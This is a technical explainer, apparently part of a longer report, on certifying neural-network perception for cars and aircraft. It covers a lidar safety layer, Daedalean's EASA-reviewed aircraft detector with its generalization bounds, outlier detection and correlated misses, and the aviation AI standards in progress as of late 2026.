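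The algorithm is guaranteed to detect any obstacle x metres away that is at least kx + b metres high, where k and b depend on the lidar and its settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The algorithm is then guaranteed to detect an obstacle 0.8 metres high from up to 60 metres away, but an obstacle 0.5 metres high from only up to 30 metres away. If the car brakes at 7 m/s² without delay, it could safely drive at up to 29 m/s in the first case and 20 m/s in the second. The maximum speed at which the guarantee keeps the car safe therefore depends on the height of the smallest obstacle it must not hit.

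Perception Simplex also brakes for obstacles that are not in the car's way, because it treats everything in view as critical. Bansal and colleagues reduce this unnecessary braking in two ways. The safety layer first reports the obstacle to the planner and stops the car only if the planner can't find another safe path. It also uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries to brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, only release the accelerator for those in a neighbouring lane, and ignore those beyond.

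The safety layer is normally forbidden from using the network's output, because one error could then disable both the main layer and the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee survives if lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other and the lanes are correct. If both functions fail, a safety layer that uses the network's output is riskier than an independent one. Suppose that a lane error causes an accident by itself in 20% of cases and misleads the safety layer in 50%. Suppose also that an obstacle missed by both layers causes an accident in 90% of cases. When the network gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong, the probability of an accident is 20% with an independent safety layer, 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 56% with one that uses the network's output, and 92% with no safety layer.

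Such double failures may not be rare, because both outputs in the team's main test system come from a single network, TransFuser++, and one cause could plausibly affect both. The tests ran in simulation, in clear daylight and without traffic, with a parked obstacle that the network failed to detect. TransFuser++ cannot take instructions from the safety layer, so the team tested the replanning separately, with another driving system.

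The guarantee also holds only if the sensors work and obstacles stand still or move away from the car, so it would not have covered the woman in Tempe, who was crossing the road. A layer that reacts to any obstacle might still have stopped the car in time. With the lane rule, the layer would probably only have released the accelerator until she reached the car's lane, and by then it was too late to stop.

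A safety layer raises the network's permitted miss rate only modestly. Suppose the layer prevents 99% of the crashes in the stopped-car example, independently of the network. The network may then produce a harmful sequence 100 times as often, but its permitted miss rate rises only from 4.2% to about 6.2% of frames. The layer helps more with cars that the network misses in every frame. If the network misses one stopped car in 1,000 this way, the layer cuts the resulting crashes from one in 1,000 approaches to one in 100,000, which is still 200 times the target.

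## An aircraft detector examined with the European aviation regulator

Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, has built a camera system that uses a neural network to detect other aircraft. From July 2020 to May 2021, after an earlier joint project on a network that guides landings, the company and EASA worked out what evidence could justify certifying such a network. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The team included employees of both organisations, and EASA drew on their work for its general guidance, so a company seeking certification helped shape the requirements for it.

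### From camera images to tracks

Many aircraft carry collision-avoidance equipment that detects only aircraft with compatible equipment. Daedalean's system supplements it by also finding aircraft that have none.

A camera on the aircraft's nose takes 12-megapixel images, and conventional software cuts each one into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A convolutional network draws boxes around the aircraft in each tile and gives each box a class, such as fixed-wing aircraft or drone, and a confidence value. An image of 4,290 by 2,800 pixels needs at least 54 tiles. If the network raised a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 tiles, independently of other tiles, about 5% of full images would contain a false alarm.

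A tracker, which is also conventional software, links detections of the same aircraft across frames. The first detection starts a tentative track, which the tracker reports only after further detections confirm it. If the network then misses the aircraft in some frames, the tracker extrapolates the aircraft's path. If the misses continue, the tracker deletes the track.

Cima and colleagues consider using the system to advise a pilot or to provide input to the flight computer of a fully autonomous aircraft. Both uses are limited to daytime flight in good visibility, at least 300 feet (91 metres) above the ground.

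### The W-shaped process

Aviation engineers often picture development as a V. They work down from requirements to code and then back up through tests of the code, the components and the whole system. This process does not suit a network, because nobody writes its behaviour as code. The usual check that tests have exercised all of the code also becomes meaningless. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's units to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

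Daedalean and EASA therefore added a second V for learning, which turns the shape into a W:

1. Engineers derive requirements for the network from those for the system, including its operating conditions.
2. They collect and label images that match these conditions and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose metrics and candidate designs, then train the networks and compare them on the validation set.
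4. They evaluate the chosen network on the test set and pass its failure cases on to the safety assessment.
5. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and verify its accuracy, speed and memory use there.
6. They check independently that the data met the requirements and that the team used them correctly, then verify the requirements for the whole system.

The fifth step matters because engineers often simplify a network to make it fast enough, for example by storing its weights less precisely. The simplified network may make different errors, so the test results from the fourth step may not apply to it.

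### Generalization bounds

A generalization bound limits how far a network's error in use can exceed the error that engineers measured. Cima and colleagues state it in this form:

average error in operation < error measured during development + ε

The margin ε shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows. These bounds hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%, because the test images can always happen to be unusually easy for the network.

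The simplest case is a single finished network and n independent test images that played no part in its development. If every answer is either right or wrong, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin at 95% confidence of

ε = √(ln 20 / 2n).

| Independent test images | Margin |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 percentage points |

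If a network misses the aircraft in 10% of 10,000 test images, engineers can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below 11.2%. To make that margin of 1.2 percentage points ten times smaller, they need 100 times as many images.

The margin grows if engineers test several networks and keep the best, because its score may be partly luck. With 100 candidates, ln 20 becomes ln 2,000, and the margin for 10,000 images rises from 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points. Cima and colleagues therefore allow engineers to evaluate several networks on the test set only under careful control.

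Other bounds take the learning method into account. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) gives their general form as the measured error plus a margin, which is a complexity term divided by the number of samples. If the complexity term is 500, the margin is 5 percentage points with 10,000 samples and 2.5 with 20,000, so each further point of reduction requires more data than the last. Classical complexity measures grow with the number of weights. For a large network they can give a margin above 100%, which makes the bound uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%, so researchers have developed other measures for neural networks.

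All these bounds assume that the test images and the operational images are independent samples from the same distribution. Frames from the same video are not independent. Suppose engineers have a million frames from 100 flights, and the frames from each flight all show the same aircraft in the same light. The evidence is closer to 100 independent images than to a million, and the margin is closer to 12 percentage points than to 0.12.

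The second part fails when conditions in use differ from those in the test. The bound does not cover aircraft against snow-covered mountains if no test image shows one there, as with fog in TaxiNet's case. Even if 1% of the images show snow, both in the test and in operation, a network could miss 60% of the aircraft in them and still have an overall miss rate of 10%. Cima and colleagues therefore want engineers to check the average error separately for different parts of the operating conditions. This widens the margins because each part has fewer images, such as 100 out of 10,000 for snow.

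### Detecting images outside the tested distribution

Because the bound does not cover outlier images, Cima and colleagues treat the outlier detector as an essential part of the system. They suggest three kinds of check:

- Operating parameters, such as altitude, speed, location and time of day, which engineers can compare with the stated conditions.
- Image quality, such as brightness, contrast and the amount of texture. Engineers should also measure these in separate parts of the image, because glare may hide an aircraft in one corner while the image as a whole looks normal.
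- A learned detector, such as an autoencoder, for differences that the simpler measures miss.

A colour tile contains 786,432 values, so all these methods reduce it to far fewer numbers. If those numbers are abnormal, the image is unlike the tested ones, but an image can also differ from them when its numbers are normal. For example, a well-lit airship could have ordinary brightness, contrast and texture even if no training image shows an airship. Correcting an image can also hide a problem, because software can brighten a dark image to the usual level but cannot restore details the camera never recorded.

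Cima and colleagues ask for a careful estimate of the probability that the outlier detector misses an outlier image, but they give no figure for Daedalean's system. This probability is hard to estimate because a detector that works well on one kind of outlier can fail on another, as Henriksson's experiments showed.

### Five misses in a row

The tracker can make up for isolated misses. If the network misses an aircraft in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If the five frames always fail together, the chance is 1 in 10. The table adds two cases in between with the same 10% miss rate.

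| How misses are related | Five in a row | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Half of all misses are followed by another | 1 in 160 | 1 in 5,120 |
| 1% of aircraft missed in every frame, other misses independent | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| All frames fail together | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

In the last two cases, waiting for more frames does not help the tracker, and the aircraft get closer during the delay. If the network processes one frame per second and two aircraft approach head-on at 50 metres per second each, the distance between them shrinks by 500 metres over five consecutive misses.

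Cima and colleagues describe both kinds of error. Sometimes a network fails on one image, and changing a single pixel might correct the error, so the next frame is no more likely to fail than any other. But if the network had little training data for a situation, or the situation is inherently difficult, errors are likely to continue for as long as the situation lasts. An outlier image usually causes the second kind, since an unfamiliar aircraft remains unfamiliar in the next frame.

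Common methods for combining measurements over time assume that errors average to zero and are uncorrelated. Cima and colleagues want engineers to test these assumptions, correct the training data where the network makes systematic errors, and find other protection where they cannot. The public version of their work omits the analysis of Daedalean's tracker for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check how well the tracker handles correlated misses.

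False detections that persist across frames cause a similar problem. Cima and colleagues mention a network that consistently detected traffic cones as helicopters. A tracker would tend to confirm such an error, because the network detects a helicopter in every frame.

### Severity and assurance level

Aviation engineers rate each possible failure by its worst credible effect. This table condenses Cima and colleagues' ratings for the two uses.

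| Failure | Advising a pilot | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lost, system reports it | Minor | Minor, or hazardous if another aircraft is on a collision course |
| Detection lost without warning, no collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| Detection lost without warning, collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Misleading detections without warning | Major, or hazardous on a collision course | Catastrophic |

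The ratings for the advisory system assume that pilots watch for traffic as carefully as they would without it. The Tempe crash shows that this assumption is optimistic, because the operator was looking at her phone.

The severity of a component's failure normally determines how strictly engineers must develop it, from level A for catastrophic failures through B for hazardous and C for major to D for minor ones. Developers could try to lower the level required for the network by adding a simpler monitor that hands control to a backup when something goes wrong. A 2017 ASTM standard for unmanned aircraft describes such a design, but EASA has not recognised it as a way to comply with its rules.

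Cima and colleagues argue that a monitor cannot generally replace assurance of the network. A taxiing aircraft can brake, but stopping on a runway may be dangerous, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. A monitor that detects when the network has missed an aircraft would have to detect aircraft itself, which is as hard as the network's task. Even a perfect monitor would only reveal that the network had failed. The lidar safety layer for cars in the previous section avoids some of these problems because lidar can detect an obstacle without classifying it and a car can usually stop.

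They therefore propose a high level for the network, tracker and outlier detector together, and would not lower it for an external monitor. Daedalean planned to certify the traffic detector at level C, although some of the advisory system's failures are rated hazardous, which normally calls for level B. Aviation standards allow lower levels for some independent components, but the public version omits both the fault tree and the assignment of levels, so readers cannot see how the company would justify level C.

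### Rules and standards in late 2026

EASA built much of the project's work into its guidance. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper includes Daedalean's landing system as an example, and one of the paper's objectives, LM-04, calls for quantifiable generalization bounds. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a separate research project, MLEAP, is investigating practical ways to demonstrate these bounds.

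Concept papers are guidance, and binding rules are still in preparation. EASA published its first formal proposal on AI on November 10, 2025, according to its list of *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to incorporate this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026, EASA was still "moving toward domain-specific requirements", according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

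Engineers also need an agreed standard for showing compliance. The standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, are writing one together, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first issue to networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use, at level C or below. It excludes information security and human factors. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments.

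| Document | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | AI that assists people or works with them | Published in 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Adds further AI techniques and advanced automation | Proposed; comments closed August 12, 2026 |
| EASA's first rule proposal | General specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposed November 10, 2025 |
| EASA's second rule proposal | Rules for each area of aviation | Planned for 2026 |
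| ED-324 / ARP6983, first issue | Supervised learning, up to level C | Draft; publication due December 31, 2026 |

EUROCAE once planned to publish the joint standard by the end of 2025, and the committee later aimed for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of December 31, 2026. Supporting documents, including worked use cases, are due in June 2027.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual applications instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the agency agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network has level D and only advises the pilot. This sets a precedent for certifying a learned component, but the case is much easier than that of a network that must find every aircraft on a collision course in camera images.

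### Can the statistics meet aviation's targets?

Applicants argue that the W-shaped process makes certification possible because it turns an opaque network into a component with known error rates. Engineers can then combine it with a tracker and an outlier detector, as they do with other imperfect sensors. EASA called the process "a key enabler" for approving machine learning in safety-critical applications. Daedalean's head of machine-learning research, quoted by AVweb, said the process provides elements for "performance guarantees".

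Daedalean applied for certification of the traffic detector in December 2021 and planned to receive it in 2023. EASA evidently had not approved the detector by then, since Bezzecchi and colleagues later expected EASA's first formal approvals of any AI applications to come by the end of 2025.

The guarantees are far weaker than aviation's targets. For larger aircraft, guidance generally limits each hazardous failure to about one per 10 million flight hours and each catastrophic failure to about one per billion. Even with a million independent images, the simple bound has a margin of about one in 1,000. Applicants have to use the tracker to close the gap, and the result then depends on how the detector's misses are related to one another.

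Suppose an aircraft meets another on a collision course once in 10,000 flight hours, and the system warns too late if the network misses the other aircraft in five frames in a row. If the network again misses 10% of frames and the misses are independent, a late warning would occur once in a billion flight hours, which meets even the catastrophic limit. If the network never detects 1% of aircraft but still misses 10% of frames overall, a late warning would occur about once in a million flight hours, which is ten times the hazardous limit and 1,000 times the catastrophic one. The miss rate per frame is the same in both cases, so a bound on that rate cannot distinguish them.

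An outlier detector could reduce the unreported failures to the hazardous limit, but it would have to flag 90% of the aircraft that the network always misses. To reach the catastrophic limit, it would have to flag 99.9%. The detectors in Henriksson's first study, which used small everyday photographs, fell far short of both figures at a 5% false-alarm rate. A detector designed for images of the sky may do much better, but engineers would have to show this for aircraft and backgrounds they had not thought to collect.

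They could instead test complete encounters and count five misses in a row as one failure, so they would not have to assume that frames are independent. By the 3/p rule from the previous section, demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent encounters without a failure. Those encounters would still have to represent the ones the aircraft will meet in service.

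The FAA has a different objection. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency thinks the draft joint standard puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished network. It expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as the network's expected error, the confidence in its outputs and its sensitivity to small input changes, and to show that the deployed system meets them. A generalization bound addresses the expected error, but only for inputs like those in the test.
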